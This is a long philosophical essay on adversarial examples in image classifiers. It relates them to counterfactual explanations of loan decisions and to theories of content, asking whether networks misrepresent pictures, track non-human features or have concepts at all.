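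A category's boundary can move so far that its old name no longer fits. A person who applied "duck" to ducks, lamps and clouds would not be using our concept. But a choice between two labels can't show what else falls under a category or what the network could do with it, and attributing a concept requires evidence of both. The experiments on divided models record only which human word a network assigns to a strange picture.

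If robust networks shared a way of sorting images that people lack, we would expect them to agree with each other more than with people. On these images, the 17 models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. The disagreements therefore look more like quirks of individual networks than a shared non-human category, although each network could have a non-human category of its own.

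Dujmović and colleagues found the reverse pattern in their last experiment. They selected 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks classified alike. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, while people, given plausible alternative labels, chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. These images are a better candidate for something networks share and people don't. But much of this pattern again comes from how the images were selected, as it did when Reznik and colleagues kept only images on which networks differ.

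## Adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations

An adversarial example shows that a network's output would have been different if its input had been changed in a particular way, regardless of what people see in the altered picture. Statements of this kind can also explain decisions. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan might tell her that she would have received it if her income had been higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.

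*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions, partly in response to European data protection law. Recipients could use them to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without knowing how the model works. The paper called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", noting that computer scientists already had methods for computing counterfactuals but used them to fool image classifiers.

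### The nearest input with a different output

Both kinds of search solve the same problem:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. In practice, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. Training a model holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, while this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

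Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by three variables, with income in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores zero or more:

score = 0.1 × income + 0.5 × pets − 0.5 × loans − 3.5

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a bank whose model has learned from past customers that people with more pets are more likely to repay. An applicant earns €30,000 and has one pet and two open loans. Her score is 3 + 0.5 − 1 − 3.5 = −1, so the bank refuses her a loan.

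To find the nearest input that the model would approve, we need a way to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the variable's typical variation between people, then adding the results. If that variation is €8,000 for income and 1 for both pets and loans, four ways of gaining the missing point compare as follows.

| Change | Gain in score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
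| €10,000 more income | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| €5,000 more income and one loan fewer | 1.0 | 1.63 |
| Two loans fewer | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Two more pets | 1.0 | 2.00 |

The first change is the nearest, so the bank can tell her that she would have received the loan with an income of €40,000. This distance favors changes to only a few variables. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares, spreads the change over all of them. With it, she would need to earn €5,600 more, own 0.44 more pets and have 0.44 fewer loans. This solution is mathematically correct, but no applicant could use it because pets and loans come in whole numbers.

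The choice of units also affects which change is nearest. If the typical variation in pets were 2 instead of 1, having two more pets would be the nearest change under the first distance.

### The same search over pixels

For the panda, x is a list of about 150,000 numbers. For small changes to x, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of these numbers. Suppose each number has a weight of 0.001, positive or negative, and "gibbon" is one point short of winning. Moving every number by 0.0066 in the right direction closes the gap, which is close to the ε of .007 in the actual panda case.

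In the bank's style, the explanation would be that the network would have answered "gibbon" if the first pixel's red value had been 0.0066 higher, its green value 0.0066 lower, and so on through the rest of the list. This is as true as the statement about income, but nobody would accept it as a reason. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call this difference the explanatory divide and ask what accounts for it, given that the two computations are formally the same.

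### Distance measures and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues first blame the distance measure, since most attacks make small changes to many variables, whereas a person needs a large change to a few. They also argue that perturbed images are not "possible worlds", the philosophical term for ways things might have been. According to the philosopher David Lewis, "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q happens in the closest possible world where S does. Wachter and colleagues suggest that perturbed images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They argue that a good counterfactual has to be possible as well as close, and that researchers need a better account of natural images before they can rely on counterfactuals for pictures.

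Browne and Swift answer the second point by noting that attacks also work on printed images. The toaster sticker lay on a real table next to a real banana, so the scene was possible. Wachter and colleagues may have meant only that such images are untypical, but an explanation can mention something untypical. Everyone understands "You would have received the loan if you had won the lottery", even though winning the lottery is rare. On Lewis's account, a world can differ from ours in particular facts and still be very similar to it, and a world in which one photograph has slightly different pixel values is about as close to ours as a world can be.

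Freiesleben raises a difficulty for the point about distance. The altered panda looks almost identical to the original to a person, so any distance measure that matched human judgments of similarity would also place the two pictures close together, and the search would still find the altered one. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance measure would make such results less common.

### Changing one pixel

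Browne and Swift's reply about distance relies on an attack that changes very few variables. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes only one pixel of a picture, but by any amount. Each candidate change was five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new color. The attack started with 400 random candidates, repeatedly combined them into new ones and kept whichever did better, for up to 100 rounds. It needs only the probabilities that a network gives its labels, not the network's weights.

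On the standard CIFAR-10 test pictures, the one-pixel attack changed the answers of three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the pictures they had classified correctly. On a noisier version, which included pictures the networks had already gotten wrong, the rates were between 64% and 73%. Browne and Swift's statement that one pixel is enough "in the majority of cases" is true only of the noisier version. For larger ImageNet photographs and an older network, AlexNet, the rate was 16%. In a rare case, changing a single pixel in a picture of a dog could make a network classify it as any of the other nine classes, each time with nearly 100% confidence.

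These results do not fit the idea that networks are fooled by many small changes adding up. If every number in a picture had a weight of 0.001, changing all three values of one pixel by their full range would move the score by only 0.003. Networks must therefore be far more sensitive to some pixels than to others, at least in some pictures. Su and colleagues conclude that the accumulation of tiny changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed as the cause, may not be needed to explain why networks are so easily fooled.

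Newer networks can fail in the same way. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, tested three small transformers and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They ran each network as an ordinary program, recorded where the calculation could have branched, and used a solver to look for an input that would take another branch. Changing a single input value altered the answer in 60% of 500 trials, compared with 15% for the kind of search Su and colleagues had used. It is unclear how far this extends to large systems. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies and criticized the field for relying too much on toy benchmarks.

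The altered pixel is often easy to see. In attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, Su and colleagues changed each of its color values by an average of 123 to 145 of the 255 possible steps, which can leave a conspicuous dot in such small pictures. But a visible change doesn't necessarily explain the network's answer. The counterfactual "If this pixel had been yellow, the network would have called the dog a frog" is short and mentions one visible thing, yet it doesn't explain why a yellow dot should suggest a frog.

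A change to an image can explain a network's output even if people cannot see the change. For example, an ophthalmologist might learn that a network would have classified a retinal photograph as "male" if the area around the optic disc had been very slightly darker. She would understand this even if she could not tell the original photograph from the darkened one.

### What the variables mean

Browne and Swift attribute the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples to what the variables mean to the person receiving the explanation. Income and exam grades mean something to that person, but the redness of a pixel means very little. A counterfactual can also explain a decision by naming a factor that should not have counted. An applicant who learns that a company would have hired her had she been younger understands the decision and has grounds to object to it.

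This seems largely right, but "meaning" needs some care. People understand what a yellow pixel is, but they see no connection between it and frogs. The statement about income works because applicants already know why lenders care about income, so the counterfactual only has to supply the amount. The statement about pets is an intermediate case. The applicant may wonder what pets have to do with her loan, and she has only part of an explanation until she learns about the pattern among past customers.

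Freiesleben objects that if named variables distinguished counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, researchers who attack loan models could use the methods for counterfactual explanations. Some have developed their own methods instead. For example, Ballet and colleagues asked experts which variables were irrelevant to a decision and built attacks that mainly change those. Freiesleben also points to methods that seem to produce meaningful counterfactuals for pictures without using any concepts from inside the network.

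### Falsely reported pets

Freiesleben proposes two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. The model must get an adversarial example wrong, but its answer to a counterfactual may be right or wrong. A counterfactual must be the nearest input that produces a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purpose.

To support the first difference, he imagines a classifier that is right about every picture that has a correct label. One could still search for the picture nearest to a given "3" that the classifier labels "9", and the result would really be a 9. Such a classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

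In the loan case, "With two more pets, you would have received the loan" is a true counterfactual, and the applicant could also use it to cheat. She might notice that the model favors people with pets and report two more than she has. The bank is unlikely to check, since there is usually no official record of who owns a fish or a bird. In the model above, the false report raises her score from −1 to 0, and the bank approves the loan although nothing about her has changed.

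The example shows that whether an output is an error can depend on whom the inputs are supposed to describe, as well as on the inputs themselves. An honest applicant with an income of €30,000, two loans and three real pets would produce the same inputs, and lending to her might be the right decision. Freiesleben's definition assigns a correct label to the input itself, which works for photographs of digits but less well for forms that people can fill in falsely.

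The correct label may also be unclear. Browne and Swift note that when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, there is no independent truth for the decision to match. Eventual repayment could serve as the standard, but the bank never learns whether the people it turns away would have repaid.

The second difference matters because a change that is larger than necessary can mislead. Suppose the bank tells a woman that she would have received the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and been a man. The statement is true of the model above, which ignores sex, but it suggests that her sex counted against her. Requiring the nearest input that would get the loan removes the change of sex. Attackers don't need the nearest input, and they may prefer a larger change because it transfers better to other models. The altered panda is probably not a counterfactual by this standard, because the fast gradient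 sign method takes one step of fixed size and does not search for the smallest that would work.

Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to find sensible counterfactuals for loans and misclassifications for pictures. Training pictures cover a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and pictures of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to fall where the network had no training data and its labels are unreliable. Loan data have few variables, with simpler relations between them, so the nearest alternative usually resembles a real applicant.

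His two conditions define an attack well, but I don't think they account for why some changes help explain a classifier and others don't. The classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them might label a husky "wolf" after someone adds snow to the photograph. The new label would be wrong, but the change would explain a great deal about the classifier. If a network mislabels a dog as a frog and changing one pixel corrects it, the new label is right, so this is not an adversarial example, but the pixel explains no more than it did before.

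### Where attack and explanation coincide

How similar the two kinds of search are in practice is a question that Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, answered for data with named variables. If a model's score is a weighted sum, at least near the input, the smallest Euclidean change δ that raises it by m is

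δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² the sum of their squares. They prove that with suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues gives this result, and so do two standard attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. In units of typical variation, the weights in the loan example are 0.8 for income, 0.5 for pets and −0.5 for loans, so ‖w‖² is 1.14. With m = 1, the formula gives the €5,600, the 0.44 pets and the 0.44 loans from before. Anyone who ran DeepFool on this model to attack it would get the same answer as a bank looking for an explanation with Euclidean distance.

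With other settings, the results can differ. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove limits on how large the difference can be, and these limits shrink as the original score gets closer to the target. They also compare a second pair of methods, one for explanations and one for attacks, that use a generative model to keep the altered input realistic. These two methods solve the same problem if they share a generative model and are allowed to change every variable.

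Experiments on two neural networks tested whether an attack and an explanation method ranked the variables alike by how much to change them. One network predicted people's incomes, and the other predicted whether to release defendants on bail. The average rank correlations were between 0.92 and 1.00 when both methods or neither used a generative model to look for realistic inputs, and between 0.63 and 0.74 when only one did. Whether a method looked for realistic inputs evidently mattered more than whether its designers meant it to deceive or to explain.

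This weakens Freiesleben's objection to Browne and Swift, because standard attacks on named variables give nearly the same results as counterfactual explanations. Attacks like Ballet and colleagues' differ mainly in using a distance measure that gives little weight to changes in irrelevant variables. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation. The list of changes alone may not be enough, since an applicant who plans to get two more pets and one who plans to claim them falsely would receive the same list.

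### Counterfactual pictures that people can read

Researchers have also tried to produce counterfactuals for pictures that people can use, mostly by restricting the search. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a good counterfactual should make a small but not too subtle change, ideally to a single concept, such as whether a face is smiling. The paper adds that different counterfactuals for the same picture should together reveal everything the classifier relies on.

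One approach replaces a region of the image with one from an image of another class, but *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) points out that the new region may not fit the rest of the image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds causal guidance to adversarial attacks, because attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise.

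Many recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise step by step. These methods add enough noise to a photograph to erase some of its detail, then use the diffusion model to restore the picture while steering it toward the desired label. The result tends to be a plausible photograph because the diffusion model has learned what photographs look like.

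In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) added a layer of concepts that people had named in advance. A user switches a concept on or off, and the system redraws only the relevant parts of the picture. On celebrity photographs, the method changed the prediction at least as often as earlier methods that relied on a separate classifier, and its pictures stayed closer to the originals.

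Realistic counterfactuals are easier to understand, but they can give an incomplete account of the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that counterfactuals reveal the transformations a classifier responds to most strongly. For an ordinary classifier, faint static is arguably one of these transformations, but a search restricted to realistic pictures will never find it. If a classifier labels a face "smiling" in response to either an upturned mouth or a certain pattern of static, the realistic counterfactual shows only the mouth. A person who sees it could conclude that the classifier processes faces much as people do.

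In Oueslati and colleagues' system, the classifier is also part of the diffusion model. People chose its concepts and supplied the labels for training them, which is why its counterfactuals use human concepts. These counterfactuals do not show whether a network trained only on labeled pictures, such as GoogLeNet, would learn the same concepts.

### What a changed label reveals

An adversarial example is good causal evidence of how a model's output depends on its input near a particular picture, because changing the input changed the label. It doesn't show that the same perturbation would change the label of another picture, or which of the perturbation's many small changes mattered.

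A counterfactual doesn't show that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant to the prediction. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. The changes are evidence that those predictions depended on race, but the counterfactuals that left race unchanged are not evidence that it was irrelevant. Similarly, the altered panda image shows that GoogLeNet's answer depends on faint static, but not that the answer is independent of the panda's ears.

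What the example leaves out entirely is the internal feature that carried the effect. The bank's model could calculate its score in either of these ways:

- It first computes A = 0.1 × income + 0.5 × pets, then the score as A − 0.5 × loans − 3.5.
- It first computes B = 0.5 × pets − 0.5 × loans, then the score as B + 0.1 × income − 3.5.

A might be a rough measure of wealth, since pets are expensive, and B a rough measure of how settled a household is. Either way, two more pets add one point. The two models give the same output for every possible applicant, so we couldn't use any number of counterfactuals about applicants to determine which quantity the bank's model computes, and would have to look inside the model instead.

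### Counterfactuals about hidden units

Browne and Swift suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal features. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a hidden unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labeled it "car". This counterfactual has the same form as the statement about income, and it includes the internal feature that the pixel version leaves out.

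The proposal requires units that can be named, and Browne and Swift admit that few can be. One unit described in the literature responds to many kinds of sports ball, but others respond to unrelated things or have no discernible meaning. A combination of units may be easier to name than a single one, but the number of combinations is practically unlimited.

Searching inside the network also doesn't solve the problem of distance. In a layer with a thousand units, the nearest change by Euclidean distance would usually be a slight shift in nearly all of them, which is hardly better than a slight shift in every pixel. The search would have to favor changes to a few units, as the loan search favored a few variables. It might also arrive at a combination of activations that no picture could produce, which would raise the worry about possible worlds again. Freiesleben is skeptical of measuring distance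 on internal features because, if a unit responds to several unrelated things, two pictures that are close by that measure may have little in common.

Even a good name for a unit can mislead when we most want an explanation. Suppose that static added to a photograph of a building raises the hubcap unit to 0.87 and changes the label to "car". The counterfactual about the unit is true, and it is more useful than the list of pixels because it identifies a step on the way to the wrong label. But the picture contains no hubcaps, and as with a unit that is normally active for gibbons, we can't tell from the name alone whether the unit is responding in error or correctly detecting something else.

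A counterfactual about a unit with no name can still be useful to an engineer. She can test the statement "With unit 2,207 at 0.87, the label would have been 'car'" on thousands of other pictures, because the network computes the same unit for each one. She can also collect the photographs that activate the unit and predict which labels will change when she switches it off. She can do much less with a yellow pixel, which may affect the label of only one photograph. A loan applicant, however, would learn nothing from a sentence about unit 2,207.

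Unit 2,207 could lack a name for several reasons. People may recognize what it responds to but need a phrase to describe it, such as "the texture of a knitted sweater." The unit may respond to unrelated things because it is the wrong part of the network to single out. Or it may track a category that nobody has yet, so someone would have to coin a word for it. The counterfactual about the unit would read the same in every case.

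## Wrong about pandas, right about something else, or no concept at all

Naming a unit already takes a position on what the unit is about. Suppose an engineer finds a part of GoogLeNet that becomes active for photographs of gibbons and raises the score for "gibbon", and that the altered panda activates it too. She could describe this in at least four ways:

- The part represents gibbons, and it misrepresents the panda as a gibbon.
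- The part represents a property that gibbon photographs share with the altered picture and that no person has a concept of. It is right about the picture.
- Nothing settles which of these two things the part represents, so there is no fact about whether it is wrong.
- The part does not do what a concept does, so the network had no concept to misapply.

All four descriptions fit the same pixels, the same activity and the same label, and they would fit another successful attack equally well. Choosing among them requires a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

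Calling an adversarial result a "misclassification" assumes the first description. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called StopSignDetector that learned from one pile of photographs with stop signs and another without, and that blinks when it detects a sign. A few strips of colored tape on a sign can stop it from blinking. They point out that this is a misclassification only if the network really was a stop sign detector. It blinks in response to some complicated property of the pixel values, which they call S. Most pictures in the first pile had S and most in the second lacked it. The tape removed S, so the network didn't blink, just as it doesn't for any other picture without S.

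Cappelen and Dever argue against people who would stop talking about content and treat the blinking simply as good evidence of a stop sign. The blinking is good evidence only if S and stop signs keep occurring together, and training on two piles of photographs gives little reason to expect that. They don't conclude, however, that the network is about S.

### Gibbon, or gibbon-or-altered-panda?

According to the simplest theory of content, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls this the crude causal theory, according to *Covariance II*, a chapter about him. The chapter describes two immediate problems with the theory. Some things that are not cats cause the "cat" state, and some cats fail to cause it. The altered panda raises both problems, because it causes "gibbon" and fails to cause "panda".

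The attack on the panda is repeatable, so suitably altered pandas cause the "gibbon" state about as reliably as gibbons do. By the crude theory, the state then means "gibbon or altered panda", which is true of the altered panda. Any other reliable mistake would also become part of the meaning. This is the disjunction problem. A theory of meaning has to explain why a state caused by both dogs and blows to the head means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known form of the problem to a paper by Fodor (1984). Fodor stresses there that the belief that it is raining is essentially the one whose truth depends on whether it is raining. But if "gibbon" is true of everything that causes it, as the crude theory implies, no belief about gibbons can be false.

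We must also choose which step in the causal chain a state is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that a dog causes a brain state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and that the state could be about any of these. GoogLeNet receives only numbers from an image file. Its "gibbon" state could be about the ape, the photograph or a certain arrangement of numbers, and the altered picture does contain the numbers that activate it. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both difficulties with one theory "the hard problem".

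An obvious repair is to count only what causes the label under good conditions, such as when nobody has tampered with the photograph. This excludes the altered panda. But networks also mislabel some untouched photographs, so the conditions would have to exclude those errors too. If "good conditions" just means the conditions under which only gibbons cause the label "gibbon", the repair is circular, because it depends on the content it was supposed to explain.

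The second description of the panda case often rests on a similar assumption, that a state must represent whatever it reliably responds to. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that a state might be wrong in the same way every time. For example, objects may have no colors, in which case our color experiences always misrepresent them. If reliable error is possible, showing that a unit always responds to a fine pattern is not enough to show that it represents that pattern.

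### Which cause depends on which

Fodor published his own solution in 1987. It determines what a state means by finding which cause would still produce it if the others did not. Dogs would still cause the "dog" state if blows to the head did not, but blows to the head would not cause it if dogs did not, so the state means "dog".

Adversarial training allows a rough version of this comparison for networks. A network trained in this way mostly stops calling altered pandas gibbons, yet it still recognizes gibbons. Conversely, if GoogLeNet had never learned to answer "gibbon" for gibbons, nobody could have made it give that answer for a panda by the usual attack. On this comparison, the state means "gibbon" and the network is wrong about the panda. (The test is rough because retraining produces a different network, while the theory concerns dependence within a single system.)

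Whether GoogLeNet is wrong about the altered panda can depend on how it recognizes gibbons. Suppose it uses only a fine pattern that is common in photographs of gibbons. Gibbons would then activate its "gibbon" state only because the pattern does, and the pattern would activate it even in a picture of a chair. The state would therefore mean the pattern, and the network would be right about the altered panda. But if GoogLeNet also uses the animal's long arms and face, gibbons would activate the state even without the pattern. An experimenter could test this by filtering the pattern out of gibbon photographs and counting how many the network still recognizes without retraining.

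### What training rewarded

Teleological theories hold that content depends at least partly on function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about research on the insides of networks, explains the appeal of this idea. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they did not spread among our ancestors because of the noise, so thumping is not their function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating horses and still respond to a cow at night, which makes misrepresentation a kind of malfunction.

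For living things, the philosopher Ruth Millikan derives such functions from natural selection. Fred Dretske also allows them to come from learning. In the philosopher Stich's summary of Dretske's account, conditioning can link an internal state to a movement because the state indicates some condition in the world, and indicating that condition then becomes the state's function. Training a network looks similar. The algorithm strengthens a unit's influence on the label "gibbon" because the unit's activity has correlated with that label. The practical lesson in the dialogue is that researchers who want to learn what a unit represents should examine what training optimized it for as well as what it does.

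The usual training objective for a classifier gives a clear verdict on the final label. For each picture, the cost is

−log p(correct label)

where p is the probability the network assigns. If the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of a panda, the cost is 0.51. If a perturbation lowers this to 0.01, the cost rises to 4.61. By the standard that shaped the network, its answer has become much worse. One could object that training rewarded agreement with the people who labeled the photographs, whether or not they were right about the animals. But those people would have called the altered picture a panda too, so the answer is a failure either way.

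It is less clear whether an internal unit is wrong about the picture or right about something else. Philosophers have long discussed a frog that snaps at flies. Its internal state also responds to air-gun pellets, so the state could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". These mostly occurred together in the frog's evolutionary past, so selection alone does not seem to favor one meaning over the others. If gibbons and a fine pattern occurred together in GoogLeNet's training pictures, training may likewise not settle whether a unit means "gibbon" or the pattern.

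One proposal is that what a state represents depends on how other parts of the system use it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the alarm call for leopards and look up when they hear the one for eagles. Each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. Similarly, people who use GoogLeNet's label to find pictures of gibbons succeed only if the pictures show gibbons, so the label is about gibbons. An internal unit is used by the layers after it. In training, anything that reliably led those layers to the right label would have worked, including a fine-grained pattern. Training therefore gives clearer grounds for saying that the label misrepresents an image than for saying that the unit does.

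In the retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, training can favor the pattern. In the version with random labels, "cat" had no connection with the visible animal, so training a new network on the perturbed pictures rewarded "cat" almost entirely for what the perturbation had added. On a teleological theory, there is good reason to say that this network's "cat" state is about the added pattern. The network would then be right to label a dog perturbed toward "cat" as "cat", while an ordinary network would be wrong to do so. GoogLeNet, by contrast, was trained on pictures that contained the visible animals along with whatever fine patterns they had.

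It can seem odd for content to depend on history. Landau and Keren recall the philosopher Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a human being accidentally created by lightning in a swamp. According to classical teleological theories, Swampman's states have no content because they have no history. On these theories, a file of random numbers that happened to match GoogLeNet's weights would also label the altered panda "gibbon" without misrepresenting anything. The philosopher Nicholas Shea softens this result by allowing functions to come from learning, design and repeated successful use. Swampman would then acquire content as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results.

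Cappelen and Dever also look outside the system. They hold that only external factors, such as causal history, determine a network's content, and that nobody can find that content in its internal computations. Causal history could explain why the label is about gibbons, but the engineer still has to look inside GoogLeNet to learn which part of it carries information about gibbons to the label.

### What follows from "gibbon"

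Functional-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, hold that the meaning of a representation is its role in perception, thought and decisions, including the effects it would have in circumstances that never arise (Block, 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). Block (1986) recommended this approach to meaning for cognitive science in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*.

A person who decides that an animal is a gibbon can conclude that it is an ape, that it has no tail and that it probably lives in trees. GoogLeNet computes a score for "gibbon" and compares it with the other scores, without inferring anything further about the animal. On a functional-role theory, its "gibbon" output therefore has very little meaning, which favors the fourth description.

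Units in earlier parts of a classifier have richer roles. The dog-head unit that Olah and colleagues described draws on units for fur, eyes and snout. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, treats such connections as evidence about what a unit means, especially when several classes share a feature. One scene-labeling network developed a unit for airplanes, which helped it recognize both airfields and hangars, although nobody had trained it to label airplanes. Räz still allows that an adversarial example may simply be a failure to represent anything.

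Williams and colleagues describe another family of theories, based on a match between the structure of a network's states and the structure of the things they represent. If the distances between a network's states for cities resembled the distances between those cities on a map, this would be a reason to think the states represent the cities' locations. In the panda case, researchers would ask whether the "gibbon" state is related to the states for other apes, monkeys and bears roughly as gibbons are related to those animals.

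### From fooled networks to non-human concepts

Freiesleben argues that the attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts, and he infers that networks probably learn some non-human ones. He does not think the networks have merely learned faulty concepts, because some of the features behind the attacks are useful on ordinary pictures.

He distinguishes four kinds of features that could help a network tell sweaters from shoes. Some, such as shape, define the object. Some are cues that people also use, such as shoelaces, and some are reliable cues that people ignore, such as the texture typical of sweaters. Others, such as a certain background, are peculiar to one collection of photographs. People can see and name the sweater texture, so it is not an example of a non-human concept.

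The first premise of the argument is also doubtful, because someone who has a concept can still misapply it. People have only human concepts, by definition, yet the perturbations made by Elsayed and colleagues caused people who saw the pictures briefly to confuse cats and dogs more often. A network could also misapply human concepts. The small network that stored whiskers, feathers and wheels in two dimensions had only those three features, and an attacker could still make it detect wheels that were not there.

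Even if the premise were true, the attacks would show only that a network has not learned *all and only* human concepts. It might lack some of them, or it might use something besides human concepts that is not a concept at all. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features do poorly in other kinds of training, which suggests the second possibility.

Freiesleben's evidence from transfer learning is stronger. Engineers often take a network trained for one task, adjust it with a few new examples and get excellent results on a related task. The network must therefore have learned features that are useful beyond the original labels and photographs. Being useful in new tasks is one thing we should expect of a concept, and transfer learning tests for it, although the engineers do the adapting and the results don't show whether the features are human or non-human.

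Freiesleben also offers an explanation of the panda case that requires no foreign concept. He writes that the animal's shape should overrule the altered texture, even if the texture looks very "gibbonish" to the classifier. A network could have ordinary features for texture and shape but give them the wrong weights.

### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, agrees that networks develop parts that do some of the work of concepts, but denies that these parts are concepts. He tries not to win the argument by definition. Some philosophers tie concepts to language or consciousness, which would exclude most networks from the start, so he asks for something more modest: a relatively stable, revisable representation that has at least a minimal meaning and explains what its owner can do. (He does count the lack of evidence that networks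 are conscious as a further reason for caution.)

The owner must be able to recombine such representations. In an example Boge borrows from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third as a threat. The first dog seems to have representations of individuals and of roles, and to combine them in different ways. The owner must also be able to use representations when the things they represent are absent, as animals do when they find a new route to a distant place.

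Another of his examples is Alex, a parrot studied by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg. Alex could answer questions about which properties of two objects, such as color or shape, were the same or different, even when the objects were new to him. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels take this as a sign that Alex had a small network of concepts. On their account, an animal that has a concept of one color must also have concepts of a contrasting color and of at least two properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colors.

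Concepts can also grow as people learn. A biology student may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and later connect the concept with proteins, diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network can develop this flexibility if training only minimizes one fixed cost function.

Boge says that networks have functional concept proxies instead of concepts. Relative to a set of tasks, part of a network is a proxy for a concept if it plays the same causal roles as the concept in all of those tasks but not in some task outside the set. A person can be a proxy in a similar sense, such as someone who casts your vote at a company meeting but couldn't do the rest of your job. The definition is broad enough that, according to Boge, an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", because engineers designed it that way. Networks are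 special because they can develop proxies that nobody built in.

One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network that physicists trained to predict the position of a simulated pendulum from its earlier positions. The network had to pass its information through a layer of three units. After training, one unit tracked how strongly the motion was damped, another tracked the spring constant, and the third did almost nothing. Physicists use the same two quantities, but nobody had supplied them to the network. Boge thinks it learned no concept of damping, because it had nothing to connect damping with.

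Boge's definition makes part of his disagreement with Freiesleben terminological. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has something that fills the role of the concept of addition in some tasks but not in others. Freiesleben says that she has learned the concept to some degree. By Boge's definition, what she has might count as a proxy. Whichever term we use, we still have to find out how far a network's parts can combine with each other and serve in new tasks.

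Boge's main evidence that networks have proxies instead of concepts comes from a network that generates pictures. When Bau and colleagues switched off units associated with trees, trees disappeared from the pictures. Other units produced grayish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that a network that associates beds with smudges has learned statistical links between pixels and has no concept of a bed, since nobody learns that smudges belong in a bedroom.

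But the same experiment gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. If engineers can remove the smudges and get better pictures, the network can produce the rest of the scene without them. People can also have a concept of something even when a meaningless experience accompanies it. For a while, Buckner had migraine auras only on one route through a forest, but he still had a concept of a forest.

### A little makeup

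Boge finds it far-fetched that adversarial examples reveal alien concepts. He imagines a fugitive who gets past a police officer by wearing a tiny amount of makeup, just because the officer has never seen him in person. Boge argues that nobody would explain this by saying the officer has alien concepts, and that we might sooner wonder whether the officer was suddenly suffering from Alzheimer's disease.

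The analogy works against inferring an alien concept from a single surprising failure, but it does much less to show that the network has no concept. The natural explanation of the officer's failure is that he knows what a fugitive is and made a mistake, which corresponds to the first description of the panda case. The analogy also relies on human vision to judge the size of the change. If the fugitive had to pass a police dog, a drop of scent too faint for any person to smell might be enough to fool it. We would explain the dog's failure by saying that it tracks people by smell. Similarly, the change to the panda is tiny to us but large in the direction to which the network is most sensitive.

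Boge also gives evidence that a network adversarially trained against one kind of attack often remains vulnerable to another, such as simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow hides more of the object but does not always cause more errors. Other researchers found "blind spots", pictures that people and the network both classify correctly but that produce hidden-layer activity very different from that of the training pictures. Slightly shifting and rescaling the pixel values of these pictures is enough to create adversarial examples, even after adversarial training.

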